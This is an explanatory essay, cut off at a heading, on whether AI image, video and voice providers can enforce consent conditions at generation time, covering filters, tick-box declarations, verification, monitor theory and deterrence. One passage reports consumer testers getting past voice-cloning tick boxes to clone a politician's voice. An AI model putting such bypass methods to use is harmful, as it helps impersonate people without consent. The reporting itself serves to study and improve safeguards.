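# Can AI providers enforce use conditions such as consent when content is generated?

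## What is a use condition, and what would it mean to enforce one?

Companies that offer AI image, video and voice generators publish acceptable-use policies, the rules on what people may do with the service. Many rules forbid a kind of output altogether, while a use condition permits a use only if some fact holds. The most common use condition requires the consent of the depicted person, meaning the real person whose face, body or voice the output reproduces. To enforce a use condition at the point of generation, the provider would have to find out, between the user's request and the delivery of the output, whether the fact holds. After delivery, the provider can still close the account or take down copies on its own service, but it cannot get back the user's file.

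### One request, from upload to delivery

A user might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a short video of her giving a speech. Google sells subscribers aged 18 or over a service that makes a video from up to five photographs. The provider could therefore make its first check at the account level. It can ask who the user is, how old he is and how he pays, but at that stage it has no information about the colleague.

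Next, the user submits a prompt and a photograph of a face. Software can detect the face and show the user a question before continuing. Filters then run before anything is generated. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a still-image generator, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses requests that break them. A monitoring model then examines the text and the uploaded images, including in combination, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding sentence can together produce a malicious edit. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describe a similar screen for Veo, Google's video model.

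The model makes the video only after the prompt passes. The result may still break a rule, so providers filter again. OpenAI released the video model Sora 2 in September 2025 and has since closed its app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists scans of video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions. If a Veo user asks for four videos and gets three, this last filter probably blocked the other one. When OpenAI delivers an image, it attaches signed metadata about the image's origin and an invisible watermark. These help people recognise the image as AI-made but do not prevent its creation.

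The colleague becomes involved only after the content is delivered, if at all. Google has a form for reporting images and videos that another user of its Gemini app has made of someone without their explicit consent. The voice company ElevenLabs links to a similar form for stolen voices in its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026). She can use these forms only if she finds out that the content exists.

### Use conditions and content rules

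Suppose two users send the same photograph of a colleague with the same prompt, but only one has the colleague's consent. A use condition that requires consent permits that user's request and forbids the other, even though the requests are identical. A content rule forbids an output regardless of the facts behind it, so it treats both requests alike. A filter that has access only to the request can at least try to apply a content rule.

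Providers put use conditions and content rules in the same list, usually without marking the difference. For example, the *Usage Policy* (2026) of Runway, a video company, includes a use condition that customers may not use an image, video or audio of another person "without their permission". It also includes a content rule banning "adult nudity", with no exception for adults who agree.

OpenAI has two versions of its likeness rule in force. Its *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". Under its stricter *Service terms* (2026), users may not "reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent and all necessary rights". An obvious cartoon of the colleague, made without consent, would seem to comply with the *Usage policies*, since nobody would take it for real footage, but break the *Service terms*.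 Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is looser than either. It lists the use of personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent" as an example of a violation, so whether consent is needed depends on the law that applies to the user.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and has no consent clause, so the ban applies even if the person agreed. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of fal, a platform that hosts many companies' models, does mention consent, forbidding sexual depictions of a person "without their consent". But the next item forbids sexually explicit content of any kind, so explicit material is banned even with consent.

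### Why consent is a hard condition

The person whose consent is needed is usually absent when the content is generated. The provider has the user's account details, but the colleague may never have heard of the service. Unless the provider contacts her directly, it can learn her wishes only from the user, who has an interest in misreporting them.

Consent is also limited to particular uses. A colleague who agreed to appear in a training video has not agreed to appear in an advertisement or a joke at her expense. Commercial licences specify which uses are covered. A developer writing on Google's forum as Xerost, in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, describes a signed agreement with an artist and the artist's agency that extends to AI-generated video. Most people have no such written agreement. Even when the depicted person has said yes, somebody therefore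 has to compare what they agreed to with the prompt.

The colleague can also withdraw her consent later. Withdrawal can prevent new videos but can't recall existing ones, and it only works if she has some control over the system. Venice resells access to ByteDance's Seedance video models. Its developer guide, *Seedance Face-Media Consent*, describes a revocation setting in the web app of the user who uploaded the photograph, where the colleague has no control of her own.

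Some people cannot give consent in the ordinary way. In October 2025 OpenAI paused Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company held that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over how others use their likeness. That gives famous dead people a representative, but leaves open who decides for those who weren't famous, or what happens when relatives disagree. For children, the provider would need to establish who may decide on their behalf. Runway avoids this problem for its interactive characters by banning any based on the face or voice of someone under 18. Crowds are difficult because so many people would need to consent. Venice's consent text warned users that their statement covered every face in an image, so anyone uploading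 a street scene would have been vouching for strangers.

### Four strengths of enforcement

The weakest form is self-declaration, in which the user states that the condition holds and nobody checks. In the process described in Venice's guide, if the software detected a face in the upload, it halted the job and returned a text for the user to accept. To proceed, the user resubmitted the request with three confirmations set to "true", including one that the likeness was their own or that everyone depicted had consented. Venice called this an attestation, and OpenAI used the same word in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), when it let Sora users upload photographs of other people. Companies often use "attest" this way, but it is clearer to call a ticked box a self-declaration and keep "attestation" for a checkable statement, usually digitally signed, by someone who is in a position to know the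 fact and is not the user.

Next, the provider can try to infer from the prompt, the photograph and perhaps the account's history whether consent is likely. A request to humiliate the colleague is some evidence that she has not agreed to it, but a request for a birthday greeting is hardly evidence either way. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page lists "using someone's image without their consent" among the behaviours that automated systems and human reviewers look for, but does not explain how they would determine whether someone had consented. OpenAI was more open about the difficulty with Sora 2, conceding that some forms of misuse are "more contextual" and need additional information.

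Verification and attestation add evidence beyond the user's word. Verification is a check by the provider, or by a firm acting for it. ByteDance runs one for portraits of real people in Seedance. *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, a guide for users of the video-making software ComfyUI, describes a ByteDance link to a liveness check, which tests that a live person and not a recording is in front of the camera. The check takes less than a minute and gives the user an identifier for the verified person to reuse in later videos. Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) announced a "secure verification" step for people who want an avatar of themselves. An attestation would come from the depicted person or somebody entitled to speak for her. The nearest everyday equivalent is the model release, a signed permission that photographers collect. Adobe's *Generative AI content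 guidelines* require contributors to its stock library to upload a release for any identifiable person in AI-made work. However, that check happens when someone offers the picture for sale, long after it was generated, and a signed release only counts as an attestation if Adobe can establish who signed it.

The last option is prohibition, in which the provider blocks a whole class of requests regardless of consent. In January 2026, after widespread criticism of sexualised images made with Grok, its developer, then called xAI, blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. The block applied to all users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Prohibition stops more than the other three options do, but strictly speaking it replaces the use condition with a content rule instead of enforcing it.

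Providers move between these options, and not always towards more checking. ByteDance barred realistic photographs of people as reference material in its Jimeng app in February 2026, and TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that it introduced live verification at the same time. By November 2026 Venice had dropped the consent step from its public programming interface, which no longer supports media showing people, according to its *Seedance 2.0* guide. Sora loosened its rule, blocking uploads of real people at launch but accepting the user's word six months later.

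### Three measures of success

A check succeeds to the extent that it stops forbidden uses without blocking permitted ones or sending the forbidden ones elsewhere. Here, *s* is the share of forbidden uses that the check stops, *b* is the share of permitted uses that it blocks, and *d* is the share of stopped uses that then go ahead on another service. Users lower *s* when they get past the check on the same service (circumvention) and raise *d* when they move to a service with a weaker check or none (displacement). That other service may belong to a rival company, or it may be the user's own computer running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement.

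In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests to animate a photograph of another person, 800 have consent and 200 lack it. A check with *s* at 90% and *b* at 10% stops 180 forbidden videos and blocks 80 permitted ones. If half of the users denied forbidden videos get them elsewhere, *d* is 50% and the check prevents 90 forbidden videos while blocking 80 permitted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm in each video, which differs greatly between a fake speech and a fake nude.

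A check that has no information about consent refuses the 800 and the 200 at the same rate on average, so *s* equals *b*. Both are 100% under a total ban, zero with no check, and somewhere in between if requests are refused at random. A check on consent is useful only if it creates a gap between the two rates.

Outright bans can block legitimate uses. Xerost reports that Google's filter rejected the licensed artist's photograph before generation started. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, another developer, Ousmane_wodi, wrote that a filter was blocking videos of his company's own team, who had all given written consent. Someone replied on the forum that there was probably no programme for lifting the block. These are two users' own accounts and don't show how often this happens.

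OpenAI has published figures that resemble *s* and *b*, but for content rules. On sexual content that used a person's likeness, Sora 2's filters scored 98.4% for stopping unsafe material and 97.6% for not blocking benign material, in a test built from thousands of adversarial prompts. A grader can score such a test by watching the videos. The results have no row for an unremarkable video of a colleague who never agreed to it, because a grader could not tell from the video whether it should have been blocked. The newer image system card reports that 1.09% of prompts designed to produce forbidden images produced one that passed the Sunburst model's filters. It groups compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts in a catch-all category. Neither document gives a figure for *d*.

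### Age as a comparison

There is little evidence on consent checks, and the best-measured comparable case is age assurance, which means establishing a user's age or age range by any method, from identity documents to estimates from a face. Providers' policies already set age conditions alongside consent conditions, and fal, for instance, bars users under 18. Users can evade both kinds of check by lying, borrowing someone else's proof or going to a site without checks, and both raise concerns about giving personal data to a company. But age is easier to check, because the user is present and can be examined, and because age changes on a known schedule, so one check can serve for years of requests. Consent must come from the depicted person, who may not be the user, and it applies to a particular use and can be withdrawn the next day. Poor results for age checks therefore suggest that consent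 checks will also do poorly, while good results are only partial evidence that consent checks will work. They are most relevant when users depict themselves, as with Google's avatars, because the provider then only has to establish that the face in the picture is the user's.

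## Which conditions can a provider check at all?

A provider can examine its user but has no access to the colleague in the photograph. Computer scientists studied this kind of gap well before image generators existed, asking which rules software can enforce on another program or on a person who has received sensitive data. Their answers apply to AI services with little change.

### What a monitor can enforce

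Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor can use only the steps the program takes, and it cannot look ahead.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in a state that lets the program do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a state in which any attempt to send a message halts the program.

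Schneider proved that this method works only for rules with three features. The monitor must be able to judge each run of the program without comparing it with other possible runs. No later step may undo a violation, because the program might stop before reaching that step. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. A rule with these features is called a "safety property", meaning that some bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) restated the first requirement more plainly as requiring that inspecting the sequence of the system's actions be enough to determine whether it complies.

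Some ordinary rules fail this test, such as the rule that a seller must deliver once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make him deliver, and the rule is never definitely broken because he might still do so. Even a safety property can be unenforceable if it depends on something the monitor can't control. For example, no monitor can guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because it can halt a program but can't stop time from passing.

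In a video generator, the steps include the login, the prompt, the upload and the delivery. The rule "deliver no video of a person until her consent is on record" is logically simple and has the same form as the rule about messages. The monitor blocks generation until the consent arrives. But the colleague says yes in an office or on the phone, and no step inside the service corresponds to that. A run with her consent and a run without it can therefore consist of exactly the same steps, and no rule about those steps can allow one and forbid the other.

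A monitor can still stop every violation if it also stops permitted runs. Schneider pointed out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. In this sense, xAI's block on edits showing real people in revealing clothing enforced a consent condition, to the extent that the block worked.

The monitor also has to cover every route to the forbidden act. Schneider warned that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep" in the program. Likewise, a person's likeness can enter a generator through a photograph, a name or a saved character, so a check attached only to photographs would miss names and saved characters. If a user runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the provider has no monitor in place.

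### Usage control

Traditional access control determines who may open a file. Usage control also covers what people do with the file while they have it and afterwards.

Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004) sorts the grounds for a decision into authorisations, obligations and conditions. An authorisation depends on attributes of the user and the file, such as a membership or a security clearance. An obligation is an action someone must take before or during the use. A condition, in their narrow sense, is a fact about the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system. The colleague's consent would therefore count as an obligation, or as an authorisation if the system stored it as an attribute of her photograph, but not as a condition.

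In Park and Sandhu's model, the colleague is an "identifiee", someone whom the data identify, like the patient in a medical record. The model also allows for cases where someone other than the requester must act, as when parents have to agree before a child joins an online community. Checks can continue during use so that access ends when a permission lapses, which would suit a colleague who withdraws her consent to a reusable avatar. But Park and Sandhu left the relations between these parties to later work. They also noted that attributes need a trusted source, and treated building one as a separate problem.

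One of their examples shows why that omission matters. A website's system grants access only after recording that the user clicked "Accept" on a licence agreement. This makes sense for a licence, because clicking is how the user agrees. But if the text beside the button read "the person in this photograph has consented", the system would still grant access after a click, even if the colleague had not consented.

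The main distinction in *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) is between provisions, which are requirements about the past or present, and obligations, which are requirements about the future. A monitor should release data only when every provision holds and the recipient has accepted every obligation. The owner's explicit consent is one of the paper's examples of a provision. However, the paper covers only provisions that the monitor can observe and leaves the others to future work. It therefore doesn't cover consent that a colleague gives outside the service, because the monitor can't observe it.

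They did have a method for unobservable obligations. In their example, one government agency gives another a citizen's record, which the recipient must delete within 90 days. The first agency can't see whether the deletion happens, so before releasing the record it makes the recipient accept a possible audit and a penalty. After 90 days it can send in an auditor, and it applies the penalty if the record is still there. This guarantees a penalty for every violation only if an audit follows every violation and the auditor can tell whether the record is gone. Random audits can miss violations, so the method then depends on the threat of a penalty to deter them.

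In *Distributed Usage Control* (2006), Pretschner, Hilty and Basin then sorted obligations by what the party releasing the data can do about them. They wrote that it can prevent violations of some obligations and detect violations of others in time to impose a penalty. They compared detection to traffic cameras, which don't stop drivers from running red lights but allow the police to fine them. Where the releasing party can't observe compliance directly, it may be able to observe compliance with a weaker rule. For instance, it is hard to show that a file is gone but easier to show that the delete command ran. For the remaining obligations, it can only obtain a promise and perhaps remind the recipient of it later.

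### Where the evidence lies

The rules in acceptable-use policies depend on four kinds of facts: what is visible in the content, facts about the user, facts about a third party, and what the user will do later.

Nudity is visible in the content, so software or a human reviewer can check the finished image for it before delivery without outside evidence. Most rules that can be checked this way are content rules. Mistakes come from poor recognition, so better models should reduce them.

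Age and profession are facts about the user that don't appear in the request, but the user can present a document or show their face, and a professional register can confirm a licence. The easiest facts to check are the provider's own decisions. OpenAI, for example, forbids national security and law-enforcement uses without its own "review and approval", and it can keep a list of the customers it has approved. It also forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This condition is harder to check, because a register can show that a customer employs a doctor, but not that the doctor reads the advice the tool gives patients.

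Consent and ownership are facts about third parties. Rules on using a person's likeness are the main example of conditions that depend on such facts, but OpenAI also requires consent from the people in a facial recognition database, and Google forbids tracking people without their consent. A statement from the depicted person is the best evidence of consent, and a signed release is a weaker substitute. Ownership of a photograph may be better documented, for example in a contract with the photographer. Any of this evidence could be sent to the provider as a digitally signed proof, but somebody has to obtain it first.

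A provider cannot check conditions on future conduct when it generates content, and no document could prove compliance in advance, because the conduct has not happened yet. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train competing models, even if they collected the outputs for another purpose. OpenAI and Google require human oversight when AI automates important decisions about people, for instance in employment or insurance. ElevenLabs' policy covers how people use its output as well as the output itself.

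A provider can sometimes meet a condition itself instead of relying on the user's promise. For example, it can put a label in a video file, although the user may remove it later. It cannot do the same for a promise not to deceive, because whether a file deceives people depends on how the user presents it. A fake speech by the colleague deceives people if the user circulates it as real, but it is harmless if he plays it at her leaving party with her agreement.

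Some rules combine conditions from several groups. OpenAI's ban on confusing uses of a person's likeness, for instance, depends on how realistic the image is, whether the person agreed and how the user presents the result. A filter can assess the realism but has little evidence about the other two.

### Two identical requests

When a condition depends on a fact about a third party, a rule based only on the request has a minimum error rate. Suppose many users submit the same photograph with the same prompt, and a share *p* of them lack the depicted person's consent. The rule cannot distinguish between these users, so it can only refuse some fraction *r* of the requests at random. It then wrongly allows *p*(1 − *r*) of all requests and wrongly blocks (1 − *p*)*r*. The sum of these errors is linear in *r*, so it is lowest when the rule either allows everything or refuses everything. Allowing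 everything gives an error rate of *p* and refusing everything gives 1 − *p*, so no such rule can have an error rate below the smaller of the two.

If *p* is 2%, allowing 10,000 requests lets through 200 violations, and refusing them all blocks 9,800 legitimate requests. Deciding by coin toss produces about 5,000 errors, letting through about 100 violations and blocking about 4,900 legitimate requests.

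These figures don't depend on the quality of the model. A human reviewer with the same photograph and prompt would face the same limit. Even a model that always refused when told that consent was missing would need to get that information from someone.

The two errors are rarely equally bad. If one violation does as much harm as *k* wrongful refusals, refusing everything is better than allowing everything once *k* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 49 when *p* is 2%. A provider could reasonably decide that a fake nude passes that threshold and a birthday greeting does not. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". According to the document, some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline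 even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. By the formula above, refusing at one in 1,000 makes sense if one violation does more harm than 999 wrongful refusals.

By this argument, a filter cannot enforce a consent condition by analysing requests more closely when requests with and without consent are identical. The argument does not apply to content rules. The errors may also be tolerable in some cases. If only one request in 10,000 lacked consent, and the harm in each such case were mild, a provider could allow every request and be right nearly every time.

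### When the requests differ

One objection is that real requests are seldom identical, so a filter can flag a request for humiliating content more readily than one for a birthday greeting.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests are humiliating and that 120 of these lack consent, which leaves 80 violations among the other 9,800. Refusing only the humiliating requests stops 120 violations but blocks 80 permitted requests and lets the other 80 violations through, so the total falls from 200 errors to 160. In general, the lowest possible error rate is the sum, over all the groups of requests that the model can distinguish, of each group's share of the traffic multiplied by the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* within that group. A better model can lower the error rate by telling more groups apart, but the original limit still applies within each group. In this example, the model can't distinguish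 the 80 violations among the 9,800 ordinary requests from the permitted ones.

Context also comes mostly from the person with a reason to falsify it. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a question to a chatbot about viral proteins may be harmless or harmful depending on who is asking and why, and that adversaries can easily invent a reassuring story. In the example above, if half of the 120 users worded their requests more blandly, the same filter would stop only 60 violations and still block 80 permitted requests, for a total of 220 errors, more than if the provider had allowed everything.

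Anthropic gives unverified explanations more weight. In its document, it accepts that Claude typically can't check what people say about themselves, but holds that the reasons they give still make a harmless or malicious reading more or less likely. It adds that a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it does little for a colleague who has already appeared in the video.

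A provider can also fulfill a safer version of a request instead of allowing or refusing the original. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of how language models answer ambiguous requests, distinguishes refusals, high-level answers, direct answers, and concrete answers to a safer version of the task. Direct answers were often unsafe, while answers to a safer version were unsafe much less often. A video provider could similarly have an invented presenter give the speech. This avoids the need for consent, but a user who has the colleague's permission still doesn't get a video of her.

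### Paying for new information

The limit disappears once the provider obtains evidence from outside the request, for example by asking the depicted person. A check that wrongly allows 5% of the requests without consent and wrongly rejects 3% of those with it would let through 10 violations and block 294 legitimate requests out of the 10,000. That makes 304 errors, more than the 200 from allowing everything, but the check would stop 190 violations and block only about 1.5 legitimate requests for each. A total ban would block 49 for each violation it stopped. With *p* as low as 2%, the rate at which the check rejects legitimate requests matters a great deal because they far outnumber violations.

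Wybitul proposes that a language model's provider sort sensitive outputs into categories and release each category only to users with suitable credentials. The scheme has not been tested. An identity check, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user, would be enough for moderate risks, while the riskiest biology would require a biosafety certificate. To limit the burden, a provider could demand verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users would then be no worse off, since they could still accept the refusal, and safety need not suffer if the checks were strict enough to deter most adversaries. Wybitul also estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He concedes that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and that requiring certificates unavailable in some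 countries would shut out legitimate researchers.

The scheme suits conditions about the user. A biosafety certificate, for example, is direct evidence of what the provider wants to know. An identity check on the man who uploaded his colleague's photograph might deter him, and it would identify him if she wanted to pursue him afterwards, but it would not establish whether she had consented.

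## What does a tick box achieve?

Identity checks cost money and can put customers off, so many services rely on self-declaration. A ticked box could reduce misuse even though nobody verifies the answer, because some people dislike telling a direct lie and others fear the consequences of being caught.

### Who relies on the user's word

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using six commercial products. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded statement of consent and Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but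 neither safeguard was foolproof.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the study's limits: a small sample, some reliance on companies' own reports, and companies that never replied. These hardly affect the main result, since a single successful clone shows that nothing technical prevented it. They matter more for judging a company's other safeguards. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that one of the four companies said it already screened customers and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures, though blocking famous voices would not protect the colleague.

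Speechify was still using a tick box in 2026, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and attorneys general. Users ticked the box and could type any name. The software also showed them a script to read aloud, but it accepted audio that didn't match. Testers had to affirm that the voice they were cloning did not belong to a celebrity or politician. They did so, cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech, and made it repeat the 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. These are a campaign group's allegations and cover only one of the six companies.

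OpenAI's video app Sora combined a declaration with other safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI said that users could upload photographs of family and friends after declaring that the people shown had consented and that they themselves had the rights to the picture. It filtered the resulting videos more strictly than those made with "characters", the reusable likenesses that people created of themselves and could withdraw. The filters were tighter still for photographs of children and young-looking people, and every video made from a photograph of a person carried a watermark when shared. OpenAI therefore allowed less when it had only the user's word for consent, which seems sensible, since that is weak evidence. The announcement included no figures on false declarations, and Sora closed about a month later, on 26 April.

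OpenAI also makes consent a contractual duty for Prompt-to-Voice, which lets business customers create synthetic voices from written descriptions. ConductAtlas' *Public Image No Rights Outside Services*, a page that tracks changes to OpenAI's terms, dates the clause to 17 October 2026. Like OpenAI's rule on likenesses, the clause requires express consent. It also requires customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and hold their own users to the same rules. OpenAI normally promises to cover its API customers against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, with some exceptions, but it excludes Prompt-to-Voice, so customers have to meet any such claims from voice actors without OpenAI's indemnity.

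### Do people lie less after signing?

A 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that people were more honest on tax and insurance forms if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Governments put time and effort into applying the idea. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six new studies with 5,794 people. All five original authors took part. One of the new studies repeated a laboratory experiment from the 2012 paper with 1,235 people instead of 101.

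The team also re-examined the original field experiment, in which insurance customers reported their cars' mileage. The two groups' average odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed. The journal later retracted the 2012 paper over concerns about fabricated data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

These failures concern the position of the signature. Whether signing is better than not signing is a separate question, as Kristal and colleagues stressed, and small experiments have given conflicting answers. In *Collective Honesty?*, two of the 20 people working alone who had to sign exaggerated their results (10%), compared with nine of the 23 who did not have to sign (39%). These groups are too small for the result to be reliable.

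*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting items, then reported their earnings and paid a 35% "tax" on the reported amount to the Red Cross, with no penalty for lying. Among people who took no oath, 31.3% under-reported their earnings. A general promise to give honest information reduced this to 27.5%, and a promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task reduced it to 18.5%.

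Only ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect. Explicit oaths, such as a statement that misreporting was forbidden, did well, while appeals to trust, empathy or good character did little. On average, retyping an oath was no better than ticking a box. But retyping did seem to help with the most effective oath. People who retyped it declared an average of 92.4% of their income, compared with 86.9% for those who ticked a box.

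The wording of a consent box therefore matters. "I have the necessary rights" is vague enough that a user could tick it sincerely because he took the photograph himself. "The woman in this photograph has agreed to appear in this video" is harder to tick in good faith if nobody has asked her. The companies in the Consumer Reports test seem to have used the vaguer wording. IT Brew reports that users confirmed they had a legal right to clone the voice, although NBC Miami reports that they confirmed they had the speaker's authorisation.

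The best oath cut the share of people who lied by about two-fifths. If a consent box did equally well, it would prevent about 80 of the 200 violations in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. The real effect is probably smaller. The tax at stake in the game was only about 20 pence per person, and someone who sets out to humiliate a colleague has a stronger motive to lie. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an analysis of 124 earlier results in which honesty pledges had a modest average effect. That effect might be half as large after correcting for unpublished failures. Field studies on tax, exams and insurance had mixed or null results. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, the behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi said the effective oaths still needed testing in real settings.

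### What a declaration does in law

A declaration gives the user notice of the rule, so he can't easily plead ignorance later. A false declaration breaches his contract with the provider and can serve as evidence of intent. A man who stated that his colleague had agreed, without asking her, will struggle to present the video as an honest mistake. The declaration also helps the provider argue that the user is to blame.

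The contract is less useful than it looks. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that AI companies probably own no copyright in their models' outputs and may own none in the models' parameters. In some jurisdictions, courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy. The terms also bind only people who agreed to them, so if the user posts the video of his colleague and a stranger reposts it, the terms don't bind the stranger.

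According to Henderson and Lemley, by early 2025 no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, and account suspensions were the only sanction in use. The licences of open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost all contain terms that would rule out non-consensual intimate images, yet their developers had not tested these terms by suing the many people who made such images.

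These objections apply with less force to a consent declaration on a hosted service. A company can stop serving a customer without relying on copyright, and the user's statement is about another person's agreement, not the copying of an output. Henderson and Lemley expect terms on responsible use to fare somewhat better in court than terms that restrict competition. But a provider suing over a false declaration would struggle to show much loss of its own, because most of the harm falls on the colleague. She is not a party to the contract and would usually have to rely on some other law.

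A tick box may also fail to shift much liability to the user. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify's box is itself deceptive because it gives the impression of a safeguard that does not exist. Consumer Reports concluded that products with minimal safeguards may breach existing consumer protection law. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. If regulators or legislators adopt these views, a declaration that the provider does not verify could add to the provider's liability.

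### When does lying pay?

Let *G* be what a user gains from a forbidden video, *q* the chance that he is penalized for it, and *F* how bad the penalty would be for him. If he has no qualms about lying, he goes ahead whenever *G* is greater than *q* × *F*. A box deters him only if it raises *q* or *F*, or makes him believe either is higher. For someone who dislikes lying, the discomfort adds to *q* × *F*, but the research on oaths suggests that it is often small.

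Suppose the gains of the 200 violators in the earlier example are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The colleague discovers the video in one case in five and reports it half the time. The provider can trace four in five of the reported videos to an account, and it acts on half of those. Multiplying these figures gives a *q* of 4%. If the penalty is an account ban and replacing the account costs the user $20, the expected penalty is 80 cents. That deters only the one or two users who stand to gain less than 80 cents.

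| What follows a false declaration | *q* | *F* | Expected penalty | Users deterred, of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account ban | 4% | $20 | $0.80 | 1 or 2 |
| Account ban, with perfect tracing | 5% | $20 | $1 | 2 |
| Account ban, if the colleague always sees the video | 20% | $20 | $4 | 8 |
| Account ban in every case | 100% | $20 | $20 | 40 |
| $1,000 penalty | 4% | $1,000 | $40 | 80 |

All these figures are invented, but they show why better detection achieves little when the penalty is small. Even if a ban were certain, 160 of the 200 violators would still be better off lying. A $1,000 penalty would deter twice as many users, although only 4% of violators would pay it. However, to collect $1,000 the provider needs the user's real identity, which it doesn't need to close an account.

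On the earlier measures, a declaration has a very low *b* because someone with consent only has to tick the box. A provider therefore loses little by asking, but *s* depends almost entirely on what users expect to happen if they lie.

Those expectations need not be accurate. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) set up a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. They recorded 528 people, probably mostly Australian men aged 18 to 32, who clicked on an advertisement for it. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who first read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38% of those whose warning included an animation of a man being arrested.

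No one in the experiment was in danger of arrest, so the warnings must have worked through what the men believed or felt. This suggests that a consent box should state the legal consequences of lying. The warning could have less effect on a video generator, because the one in the experiment concerned images of minors, and many false declarations would involve less serious offences or none. Prichard and colleagues also measured attempts to enter the site, not uploads, and could not tell whether the men who turned back went to another site. Users might stop believing such warnings if nothing ever happened to people who ignored them.

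### Raising the chance of being caught

Logs, watermarks and signed metadata mostly help the provider trace a video. Sora videos carried visible and invisible marks, and OpenAI said its internal search tools could trace images and audio back to Sora with high accuracy. Once the provider has identified a video as its own, it can use its logs to link the file to an account and a declaration. Many Sora videos also displayed their creator's name in a moving watermark, which could help the colleague identify the person responsible without going through OpenAI.

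But tracing begins only after someone finds the video and suspects the user lied. A watermark shows that a video came from Sora, but not whether the colleague agreed to it. If the user keeps the file to himself, *q* is close to zero however good the watermark is. Sora's characters feature addressed this by showing people every video made with their likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI described no similar notice for people in uploaded photographs, and it may have had no way to contact them.

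A trace may also lead to an account that isn't in a real person's name. The Consumer Federation of America reports that Speechify asked new users only for an email address and didn't check their names. The provider can ban such an account, but the colleague still wouldn't know whom to sue. Payment records, which the police or a court may be able to obtain, could identify some users.

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to embed hidden marks in generated content. They must also require businesses that license their systems to keep the marking feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed it. Henderson and Lemley cite the law as an example of policymakers relying on private licences whose enforceability is uncertain. If a licensee ignored the revocation and the company's claim failed in court, the licensee could keep generating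 videos without the marks that help trace them.

### Raising the penalty

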